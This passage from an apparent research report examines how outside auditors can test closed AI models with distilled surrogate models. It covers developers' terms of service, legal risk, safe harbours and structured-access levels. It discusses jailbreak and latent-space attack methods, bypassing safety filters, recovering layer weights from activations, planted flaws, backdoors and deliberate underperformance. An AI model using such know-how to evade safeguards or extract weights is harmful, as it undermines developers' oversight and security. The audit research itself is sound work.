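- a search on a distilled surrogate, with some of the queries going to training;
- a hybrid, in which a surrogate ranks the auditing agent's prompts before it sends them.

All four methods would need the same limits on target queries, money and time, including the cost of renting processors and the hours people spend on setup. Repeating the comparison with limits of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries would show whether the result depends on the number of queries. The researchers should develop each method on other models first, so that none is tuned to the target. They should then run each method several times, because chance greatly affects the results of any search.

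The main result would be the number of distinct failures that recur when rerun on the target, as graded by judges who don't know which method found them. Failures that turn up while collecting training data should count toward the distilled surrogate's total. To measure recall, the researchers could repeat the experiment on open models with planted flaws, like those in *AuditBench*, while hiding the weights from the auditors. A final round on the target's next version would show how much of a surrogate's cost the auditor can recover by reusing it.

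## Terms of service, account bans and the law

An auditor has to accept the developer's terms before sending any queries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict what customers may do with a model's replies, and none makes a general exception for research.

The table below compares their rules. Anthropic's are taken from its *Commercial Terms of Service* as they stood in late November 2026. OpenAI's current agreement dates from 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives such documents. The OpenAI restrictions listed here have the same wording in its May 2025 agreement and its April 2026 version for US government buyers. Google has one set of rules for its API, the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, and another for its services in general, which Google (2026) updated in July.

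| May a customer... | OpenAI API | Anthropic API | Gemini API | Google services in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train models on the replies? | Not models that compete with OpenAI, apart from private classifiers | Not competing models, unless Anthropic approves | Not competing models | No |
| copy or reverse engineer the system? | No, and "model extraction" counts | No, and duplicating the service counts | No, and replicating any component counts | Not to extract trade secrets or other proprietary information |
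| collect replies automatically? | Yes, through the API and within usage limits | Yes, through the API | Yes, through the API | Not where a site's machine-readable instructions forbid it |
| get round safety measures? | No | Not under its usage policy | No (2024 version) | Only in Google's own testing programs |
| rely on a research exception? | No | No | No (2024 version) | Only in Google's own testing programs |

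Mistral and SpaceXAI also each forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models, according to Legal Layer's newsletter article *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* Consumer chat services are a worse source of training data than APIs. Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, have barred scraping and allowed automated access only with an API key or special permission.

### Would a private surrogate break the terms?

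Suppose an auditor opens one account in its own name, collects 10,000 replies within the usage limits, and trains an open-weight chatbot on them. The auditor keeps the copy on its own machines and uses it only to find failures.

Whether this breaks the rule on competing models depends on the meaning of "compete", which OpenAI and Anthropic do not define. A model that nobody else can use takes no customers from anyone, so the auditor has a good argument that it doesn't compete. OpenAI's exception for classifiers weakens that argument. It lets customers train models that sort or label data, as long as they don't distribute them. OpenAI would not have needed this exception if private models never counted as competing, so its lawyers could argue that the rule covers private chatbots too.

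The exception is useful to some auditors. A surrogate that only predicts whether the target will refuse a prompt is a classifier, and so are the small BERT models that *Audit Me If You Can* used to choose the most informative questions. An auditor could probably train either kind on OpenAI's outputs without breaking the rule on competing models.

The rules against copying are harder to satisfy because they apply whether or not the copy competes. Researchers consider distilling a surrogate a form of model extraction. But OpenAI lists extraction among attempts to discover the "source code or underlying components" of its systems, and training on replies reveals neither. Anthropic forbids customers to "duplicate" its services. A more faithful surrogate is closer to a duplicate, so improving the surrogate weakens the auditor's legal position.

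Google's general terms are the most restrictive because they forbid using AI-generated content from its services to develop any machine learning model, which would rule out even a private classifier. An auditor who uses the Gemini API faces a narrower rule against competing models, but the ban on replicating components still applies.

Confirming a surrogate's failures on the target can break the terms of service even if training the surrogate doesn't. An auditor who uses an unmodified open-weight model as the surrogate trains on nothing from the target, but still has to test the surrogate's failures on it. If those failures are jailbreaks, OpenAI's ban on bypassing "safety mitigations" applies. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) notes that company policies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national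 security. Direct red teaming breaks this rule more often, since every attempt goes to the target, whereas an auditor with a surrogate might send only the 50 most promising prompts. The problem doesn't arise when the failures are wrong answers to ordinary questions.

### What a breach of contract could cost

The auditor may owe little, because Anthropic's terms limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. At the two cents per exchange assumed earlier, an auditor who had bought only 10,000 exchanges would owe at most $200. The limit doesn't cover third-party claims, and the auditor may have to defend Anthropic against any that arise from a breach of the restrictions.

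OpenAI has a similar limit, but it does not apply to "willful misconduct". An auditor who trained a surrogate knowing that the terms forbade it might lose that protection. OpenAI can also claim lost profits for a breach of its restrictions, although a private surrogate would have caused hardly any.

A court order could harm an auditor more than having to pay damages, because it might bar the auditor from using the surrogate. Both companies send most disputes to arbitration but keep the right to ask a court to stop a breach. Arbitration tends to be private, so a dispute over an audit could end without a public ruling to guide later auditors.

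Legal writers disagree about whether a court would enforce the limits on outputs. Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson doubt it in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). They argue that copyright probably protects neither a model's weights nor its outputs, so it is unclear what the developer is licensing. A developer can still sue for breach of contract, but US courts sometimes reject a contract claim that would create something like a copyright where federal law provides none. In 2022, for example, an appeals court rejected the lyrics site Genius's claim that Google had broken the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Lemley and Henderson expect courts to be less likely to enforce bans on building competing models than rules against harmful uses. When they wrote, developers had suspended accounts over such terms, but none had sought damages or a court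 order.

Legal Layer argues more confidently that the limits are enforceable. It cites *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, in which the court upheld a licence restricting the use of data that copyright alone would not have protected, and *Bowers v. Baystate*, in which the court upheld a contractual ban on reverse engineering. It also describes copyright as a weak basis for a claim, partly because OpenAI assigns the rights in outputs to the customer. Anthropic also assigns these rights, but only if the customer complies with its terms.

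Legal Layer also argues that a customer who breaks a ban on distillation could face a claim for trade secret theft. US law normally lets people work out a product's secrets by studying a copy they own, but an API customer has only conditional access. The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a competitor used bots to collect tens of millions of insurance quotes and rebuild the database behind them. Anyone could get a single quote for free, yet the court treated the whole collection as a trade secret. Legal Layer concedes that no court has applied this reasoning to distillation, which estimates a model's behavior rather than copying a set of records.

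It suggests that developers of AI products ask three questions about their own conduct:

- Did they get the outputs honestly, without fake accounts or evaded limits?
- Did the terms allow training on them?
- Do the scale, automation and any concealment suggest an attempt to reconstruct the model?

The auditor in the example gets access honestly, and sends 10,000 queries from a named account, far fewer than the 16 million exchanges in the Chinese campaigns. But the auditor does want to reconstruct the model's behaviour, and the terms of service remain the weak point. In Legal Layer's view, honest access combined with a forbidden use is enough for a contract claim and plausibly for a trade-secret claim.

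An auditor can avoid part of the problem by training only on conversations that other people have posted online, as in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Legal Layer considers this the hardest case for a developer to pursue, because the person training the model never agreed to the developer's terms to get the data. But posted conversations may come from an older version of the target, and the auditor still has to accept the terms before confirming any failures on the target.

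### Losing the account

A developer can close an account without going to court. Anthropic may suspend any customer it "reasonably believes" is breaking its restrictions, and it accepts no liability for lost data or profits. It can also end the agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, so an auditor who breaks no rule can still lose access. OpenAI may suspend a customer for any violation, without warning if necessary. Google promises a right of appeal, and notice where reasonably possible.

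A ban during an audit would leave the auditor with suspected failures found on the surrogate and no way to confirm them. It could also stop other work that depends on the same account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, cite a case in which companies suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They also describe researchers who chose milder topics, delayed their work or shared findings only with friends because they feared the consequences. These reports come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they show that the fear exists but not how common it is.

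Suspensions for distillation seem to have been rare until recently. *The distillation panic*, a post on the blog Interconnects by Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, says that developers have largely not enforced the rule against competing models. Lambert knows of only one prominent case of restricted corporate accounts before the recent action against Chinese companies. Ai2 distilled its Olmo models from a mixture of open and closed models, and Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's. An auditor can't rely on this tolerance, since companies can end it at any time.

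OpenAI's terms for US government buyers let it suspend access only if the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency, not for an ordinary breach. A federal agency that audited GPT models under these terms would be harder to cut off than a university on standard terms.

### Computer-misuse and copyright law

Breaking a contract is not normally a crime, but two US statutes could apply to some audits. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database in return for money had not broken the act, because he was entitled to use it. By the same reasoning, an auditor with a valid account probably doesn't break the act merely by using the model's replies for a purpose the terms of service forbid. The Court left open whether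 a contract alone can put part of a system off limits.

An auditor who opened a new account after a ban would be in a much weaker legal position. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. An auditor who loses an account therefore has to negotiate its return.

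Since 2022, US Department of Justice policy has been not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The definition, as Longpre and colleagues quote it, covers testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability". That might include testing whether a jailbreak produces bomb-making instructions, but probably not testing for political bias. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still bring civil claims under the act.

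The other statute is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions. In October 2024, the Librarian refused one for research on bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms, not from the Act's ban. On that view, an exemption would not have helped them, because a company could still close their accounts.

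### The response to the distillation campaigns

Companies had begun to tighten their terms before the campaigns became public. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) banned attempts to extract or replicate "the underlying models" and gave weights as an example. The later version extends the ban to any component of the service. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older agreement, banned extracting models and building competing ones, but did not ban bypassing safety measures. By May 2025, OpenAI had banned that too, as well as evading usage limits.

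In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published evidence that Chinese companies were distilling their models on a large scale. Anthropic found one reseller managing more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic responded partly by tightening checks on educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Honest auditors also use these routes, so they now face the tighter checks too. Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method, but its example was a developer distilling its own models, and it did not discuss outside researchers.

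The US government then took up the issue. Lambert reported that a bill had moved out of a congressional committee and that the White House was pressing for action through an executive order. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, sets out the case for intervention in *AI Distillation Attacks*. The companies behind the campaigns presumably knew that they were breaking the terms, it argues, and went ahead because the expected penalty was trivial compared with what they gained. It recommends that the government:

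- consider adding such companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them;
- assess whether to impose sanctions under a 2022 law against the theft of trade secrets;
- explore a framework, led by the standards agency NIST, of minimum defences against distillation.

IAPS concedes that treating a model's capabilities, extracted in bulk, as a trade secret would be a novel interpretation of the law. It also acknowledges disagreement about how much distillation helps a competitor, but thinks the potential harm justifies acting anyway.

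Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, was more cautious in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She told senators that outside researchers, including academics, commonly distil models from major companies, and that people largely regard this as legitimate as long as the researchers aren't trying to compete commercially. An audit surrogate fits that description well, and a court might take her testimony into account when deciding what "compete" means. But Toner was describing a custom, and a company can still enforce its written terms.

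Toner accepted that the evidence of Chinese distillation was strong, but she thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies had kept up. She warned that many measures against distillation would also flag legitimate use, and that policies aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good. IAPS doesn't mention outside researchers. Its first two proposals target foreign companies and those that help them, so they would hardly affect outside researchers. But the NIST framework's minimum standards for detection and access would apply to every customer, including auditors.

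Lambert objects to the term "distillation attack". He thinks the wrongdoing lies in fake identities, hacking and jailbreaking, and that the term will make an ordinary research technique look criminal. He fears that new rules could amount to a ban on Chinese open-weight models built with the help of closed APIs, and that this would hurt Western academics and small companies. Such a ban would affect even auditors who never distil anything and instead borrow an existing model as a surrogate, which is otherwise the option with the fewest legal problems. Many of the experiments described in earlier sections used Alibaba's Qwen models in this way.

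### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who test a system in good faith. Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds in March 2024. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. To prevent abuse, companies could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which accounts to protect, or offer a transparent appeal to researchers whose accounts they had suspended.

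The proposal drew on a review of seven leading developers. According to Stanford HAI's summary, none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Some paid people who reported security flaws, but few gave concrete protection to research on safety, such as tests for dangerous instructions. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour.

Progress since then has been limited. Google's general terms now exempt its own safety and bug testing programs from the ban on adversarial prompting, but the exemption doesn't cover auditors outside those programs. OpenAI updated its *Service terms* in November 2026 without adding an exception for research.

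The most useful text for an auditor is HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. HackerOne runs programs through which companies invite outsiders to report flaws. A company that adopts the statement promises to exempt good-faith researchers from terms of service that would interfere with their research, though only on "a limited basis". It also promises not to sue or report them, even for bypassing technical protections. If someone else sues them, the company will help make known that the research was in good faith.

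To qualify, the research must aim to test or correct the system, avoid harm to people, and produce information used mainly to make the system or its users safer. HackerOne also lists conduct that may not qualify, for example copying an AI system, through training or by other means, in order to offer a competing product. This example doesn't exclude a surrogate that stays private and serves only to find failures, because such a surrogate is not a competing product. The rest of the definition describes an audit well.

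The auditor would still have reason to worry:

- The statement protects research conducted on the company's own system. Confirming a failure there clearly qualifies. Collecting 10,000 ordinary replies as training data is only preparation for a test, and a company could argue that it doesn't count.
- Publishing the surrogate's weights would let anyone use it as a free chatbot, which looks much more like a competing product. Other researchers would then have to check the audit without the model that produced it.
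- The company promises not to sue, but it makes no explicit promise to keep the account open. In the terms of Longpre and colleagues, this is a legal safe harbour without a technical one.
- The protection covers only research that the auditor reports to the company while its program is active.

It also binds only the companies that adopt it, and it can't authorise tests of anyone else's system. For example, an auditor who reaches Claude through another company's product would need a promise from Anthropic as well.

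HackerOne advises researchers to ask before doing anything that may fall outside the definition, which is sensible advice for anyone building a surrogate. Anthropic's ban on training competing models already exempts uses the company expressly approves. A request could state the number of queries, the account, where the surrogate will run, who may use it and when the auditor will delete it. Written approval should also cover duplication and jailbreaks, since the exemption applies only to competing products and resale. However, a developer can turn down the auditors it expects to be most critical. Longpre and colleagues found the same weakness in existing research programs, where admission can depend on whom an applicant knows at the company.

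## Structured access: what developers could give auditors instead

A developer willing to approve a surrogate in writing could also offer the auditor structured access, which is better than a copy. It lets outsiders run deeper tests on the real model under controlled conditions, without taking the model away. It ranges from a few extra numbers in each API reply to testing in a supervised room at the developer's offices.

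### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs can't audit it rigorously. A surrogate addresses some parts of their argument much better than others.

An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks to try, and no finite number of queries can rule out a failure without further assumptions. A surrogate helps the auditor choose inputs, because the auditor can try millions of prompts on it and send only the promising ones to the target. But it can't help rule out a failure, because the target may have failures that don't show up in the replies the auditor has collected.

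Casper and colleagues hope to get stronger assurances from a model's internals. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency to pander to the user's views. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. Comparing replies can reveal a difference but can't rule one out. However, if no classifier could tell from the model's activations which kind of user it was talking to, the model would have no basis for answering them differently. The logic is sound, but such a clear result will be rare, because a capable model that reads "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact somewhere. A clear result on a surrogate would not settle the question for the target, whose activations may differ.

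The weights also make it easier to search for failures. Many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones that estimate gradients from many replies or take them from an open model. When Casper and colleagues wrote, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 had come from open models. A surrogate can substitute for the weights to the extent that failures found on it transfer to the target, but those found with GCG mostly don't transfer to recent closed models. A surrogate also can't replace latent-space attacks, in which the auditor changes the model's activations directly to find failures that are hard to reach through prompts. An auditor could run such an attack on a surrogate but couldn't confirm the result on the target, because the target's API doesn't accept activations.

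A surrogate is more useful for explaining failures. Casper and colleagues warn that black-box explanations are often misleading, and that the explanation a model gives for a decision tends not to match its actual reasoning. In the experiments at Meta, an open model could often identify the sentence that led a closed model to a wrong answer, if the open model had made the same mistake. Fine-tuning a surrogate is less informative because it mostly brings out abilities the surrogate's starting model already had.

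Even with a surrogate, an outside auditor can't test a filter separately from the model behind it, or see the training data, the developer's methods or the results of its internal tests. Casper and colleagues call access to such information "outside-the-box" access. It can expose problems that prompting the model would miss. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual content, including material related to child abuse.

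It is less certain how much more auditors find in practice when they have the weights. They can still run every black-box test, so the extra access can only hurt by taking up their time. In *AuditBench*, white-box tools helped the auditing agent with the easiest models but slightly hindered it on the hardest. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box methods on closed models, so the evidence for these methods came from open ones.

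Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, since readers need to know this to interpret the results. An auditor who used a surrogate should also disclose which model it was, how many queries it took to build, and what share of its failures also occurred in the target.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues made the general argument for more access specific by defining three levels of access for testing dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. Each level includes everything in the one before.

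| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Replies, reasoning traces, versions from during training, a version without safety training, a switch for the filters | Log-probabilities, sampling settings, fine-tuning on the auditor's data, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with any training objective, the filters themselves |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance, statements about internal tests | Tool settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
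| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Major jumps, when the release depends on the results |

An auditor with only API access falls below Level 1. Charnock and colleagues classify testing the commercial product as "no external access before deployment". They note that the product's guardrails can hide the model's capabilities and that its rate limits may prevent statistically significant results.

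Even evaluators with early access may not reach Level 1. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release had a week or less, while Level 1 calls for 20 business days. In that time, an evaluator can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. More access can partly make up for a lack of time. With log-probabilities, for instance, an evaluator needs fewer samples for a precise estimate. But one kind of access can't always replace another. Charnock and colleagues expect backdoors to remain very hard to find through queries alone, even for an evaluator who has all the training data.

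### What the EU Code requires

The three levels correspond to terms in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Samwald, Bengio and Schaake chaired the working groups behind its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or show compliance in other ways. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting access to models, apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

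A company that signs the Code must normally have independent external evaluators test a model before releasing it. It must give them "adequate access", including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, raw scores, reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safety measures. It must also give them relevant information, computing power and enough time, which the Code describes as at least 20 business days for most tests. The company can skip external testing if the model is similar to, and no riskier than, one that has already passed a full assessment, or if it searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call, and fails to appoint any.

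After release, the company must give "an adequate number" of external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, the version with the fewest safety measures, and the reasoning traces of both. The same exception for similar models applies. The company chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria. It promises not to retaliate by legal or technical means against evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. This promise combines the two kinds of safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. In return, evaluators must meet conditions such as following the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

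The list of what evaluators get after release doesn't include activations or gradients, so an approved evaluator might still want a surrogate. With access to reasoning traces and unfiltered replies, they could build a much better one than an ordinary customer could. As with HackerOne's safe harbour, it isn't clear that the promise not to retaliate would cover collecting replies to train a copy.

How much access the Code requires before release depends largely on the word "appropriate". The glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to their Levels 1, 2 and 3 respectively, which makes Level 1 the minimum. They add that meeting one of the first two standards is not necessarily enough to comply.

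Other passages in the Code suggest that Level 1 is too low for a major release. Under one recital (an introductory statement of principle), appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a company can conclusively rule out the risk by simpler means. The Code also requires state-of-the-art efforts to bring out everything a model can do. It gives the example of fine-tuning, which evaluators can't do at Level 1. The Code therefore seems to call for Level 2 for most major releases. Charnock and colleagues consider that level "clearly within reach" for frontier companies.

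### Standards for auditors and audits

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard AEF-1 (Stosz and colleagues, 2025) sets minimum conditions for external evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, evaluators need "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", so the access required depends on the auditor's question. An auditor checking whether a chatbot invents quotations may need only its replies, while one checking for a suppressed ability needs to fine-tune the model. AEF-1 also recommends giving evaluators the system prompt, details of training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities, where relevant. The Forum recommends fine-tuning access for any model that customers can fine-tune.

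Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier companies. At Level 2, auditors use more non-public information and rely less on what the company says. They recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and they call for research and pilot projects to change that.

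Their audits would also cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its protection against theft, and how it makes safety decisions. A surrogate only imitates a model's behaviour, so auditors couldn't use it to examine any of these. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for instance after a change to the model. An audit that used a surrogate would need the same rule.

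### The options compared

The table lists what a developer could offer, from the smallest change to the largest, followed by three options that involve a stand-in for the model.

| Option | What it adds | Main risk | Who has offered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Precise estimates of how likely a reply is | They reveal details of the model's design | OpenAI, for some models |
| Full reasoning traces | Evidence of whether a model can't do a task or won't | Competitors could train on them | OpenAI, to the evaluation group METR in 2025 |
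| Versions without refusals or filters | The model's full abilities, and how much the safeguards help | Misuse by an evaluator or a thief | OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK and US government institutes several versions of safety filters |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Abilities that the developer suppressed | It can produce a harmful model | OpenAI, as a commercial service |
| White-box tools on the developer's servers | Almost everything the weights allow | Auditors could reconstruct weights from detailed outputs | Proposed; no outside trial on a closed model by January 2026 |
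| A mock model for practice | White-box tests that are ready to run on the real model | The mock may reveal the design | Proposed |
| A small model distilled by the developer | A surrogate with better training data | It could leak, or leave out failures | No known proposal or trial |
| A licence to distil for testing only | Legal certainty and perhaps more queries | The copy could leak or end up in a product | No known proposal or trial |

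Log-probabilities are the cheapest improvement. Suppose an auditor wants the average failure rate over many prompts, and the target fails on a given prompt with probability p. If the auditor sends each prompt once and records only whether it failed, the variance per prompt is

Var(p) + average of p(1 − p)

The first term comes from differences between prompts, and the second from the randomness of sampling one reply per prompt. If half the prompts have p = 0.1 and the other half p = 0.3, the terms are 0.01 and 0.15. An auditor who can read p from the log-probabilities removes the second term and needs only a sixteenth as many prompts for the same precision. This works when a single token, such as "yes" or "no", determines the result. For a long reply, the auditor still has to generate the text and judge it.

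Reasoning traces and model versions without safety training help most with tests of dangerous capabilities. An API-only auditor who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge, refused indirectly or deliberately underperformed. The traces may show which it was, and the versions without safety training give a better idea of the model's full abilities.

An auditor who could run white-box tools on the real model, hosted on the developer's servers, would get most of what they hope to get from a surrogate. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access, and in their comparison it allows every technique that full white-box access does except copying the weights. The auditor could run a gradient-guided search on the target itself, so they would not need to check whether the failures transfer from a surrogate.

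The developer gives auditors complete access to mock versions of the model and its data. The auditors write and debug their tests on these, then submit the tests to the developer to run on the real ones. Unlike most surrogates, the mock model only has to accept the same code as the target. This avoids the problem of fidelity, since the mock doesn't have to fail on the same inputs. But auditors lose some freedom to follow up surprising results, because every new test has to go through the developer.

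A surrogate distilled by the developer would need to be faithful, but the developer could achieve this much more easily than an outsider. It could train the copy on full probabilities and reasoning traces, and start from the target's own base model or a smaller relative. Traits can pass subliminally between models that share a base, so a copy built on the target's base might also pick up failures nobody had noticed. The auditor would use no queries to build the surrogate, so by the earlier formula it would only have to beat the hit rate of direct testing.

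The drawback is that the auditor would depend on the company it is auditing for its main tool. A developer could choose training prompts on which the target behaves well, or could accidentally leave out a suppressed ability, as in the experiments with English and Korean. The auditor should therefore measure the copy's precision independently, and its recall on target failures the developer hadn't seen when it made the copy.

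A licence to distil would be the smallest change. The auditor would still build the surrogate from ordinary replies, but without the threat of a ban and perhaps with a higher limit on queries. The developer could also exempt the auditor's account from measures that make replies less useful for training. Anthropic's terms already allow case-by-case approval, so it could offer a standard licence without changing its policy in principle.

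### The developers' side

Developers have reasons to refuse these requests, and the most serious is that deeper access makes a model easier to copy. Log-probabilities alone have revealed the width of commercial models. The risk grows if an auditor can see both the activations that enter a layer and the results of multiplying them by its weights. Write the activations for enough different inputs as the columns of a matrix G, and the results as the columns of Z. Then

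Z = W · G, so W = Z · G⁻¹

and the auditor has the layer's weights W exactly. The amount of data can also be enormous. LLaMA 7B has 32 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide, so its activations for a single prompt of 1,000 tokens come to about 131 million numbers. Around 50 such prompts would return as many numbers as the model has weights.

The usual reply is that auditors rarely need the raw numbers. A test can run on the developer's server and return only its result, such as one number per prompt showing whether a detector for lying went off. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer thinks a particular request reveals too much. They concede that nobody yet knows how to design an API that is at once comprehensive, flexible and secure. For tests that an API can't support, auditors could work at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency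 already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities.

Findings can leak too. An auditor with access to the filters learns how to get past them, and could share that knowledge or have it stolen. An auditor with an unfiltered model could use it to plan a cyberattack. Auditors who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, access limited to what each person needs, and logs of everything an auditor does. Developers also regularly hire each other's researchers, who may pose a greater risk of spreading know-how than auditors do. But Casper and colleagues doubt that, without new laws, a developer could hold visiting auditors to its rules as firmly as it holds its own employees.

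Staff time is the more ordinary obstacle. The developer's employees have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the tests, often in the weeks before a release, when they are busiest. A longer test can delay the release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the auditor tests a different version from the one customers get. Common standards such as AEF-1 would shorten negotiations, and a single liaison at the company could handle requests, but the work would still have to be done. Newer tools that protect both sides' secrets aren't ready either, because they are still inefficient for large computations and some need everyone online at once.

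Charnock and colleagues point out that companies often volunteer for outside assessments, and infer that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks. But volunteering shows only that companies find the current, limited access worthwhile. Casper and colleagues are less optimistic about voluntary access. They argue that developers have strong incentives to limit what auditors see, because a thorough audit could expose weaknesses and lead to legal liability. They also fear that black-box audits will become the norm. In 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

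### What companies have agreed to

On 29 September 2026, the White House published an accord in which six companies made voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The plan focused on independent audits and internal controls and kept the US on a path of self-regulation, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

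The accord set no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to some, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will each hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

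None of these commitments specifies what the auditor may see or when the auditor must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm and giving it the same API as any customer, so the contracts the companies sign this month will matter more than the deadline. How auditors should be paid is also unsettled. The EU's Code counts evaluators as independent only if they don't depend financially on the company. An auditor that earned most of its income from one developer would probably fail that test, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

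A contract could also give the auditor access to more than a model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records and interview staff, which might show, for example, that a company monitors its models less closely than it claims. An auditor with only API access couldn't discover this, even with a surrogate, because the models' replies don't contain the evidence.

Companies have shared a little information of this kind. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. No customer could have learned that from the API, but an auditor who gets only an assurance has to take the company's word for it.
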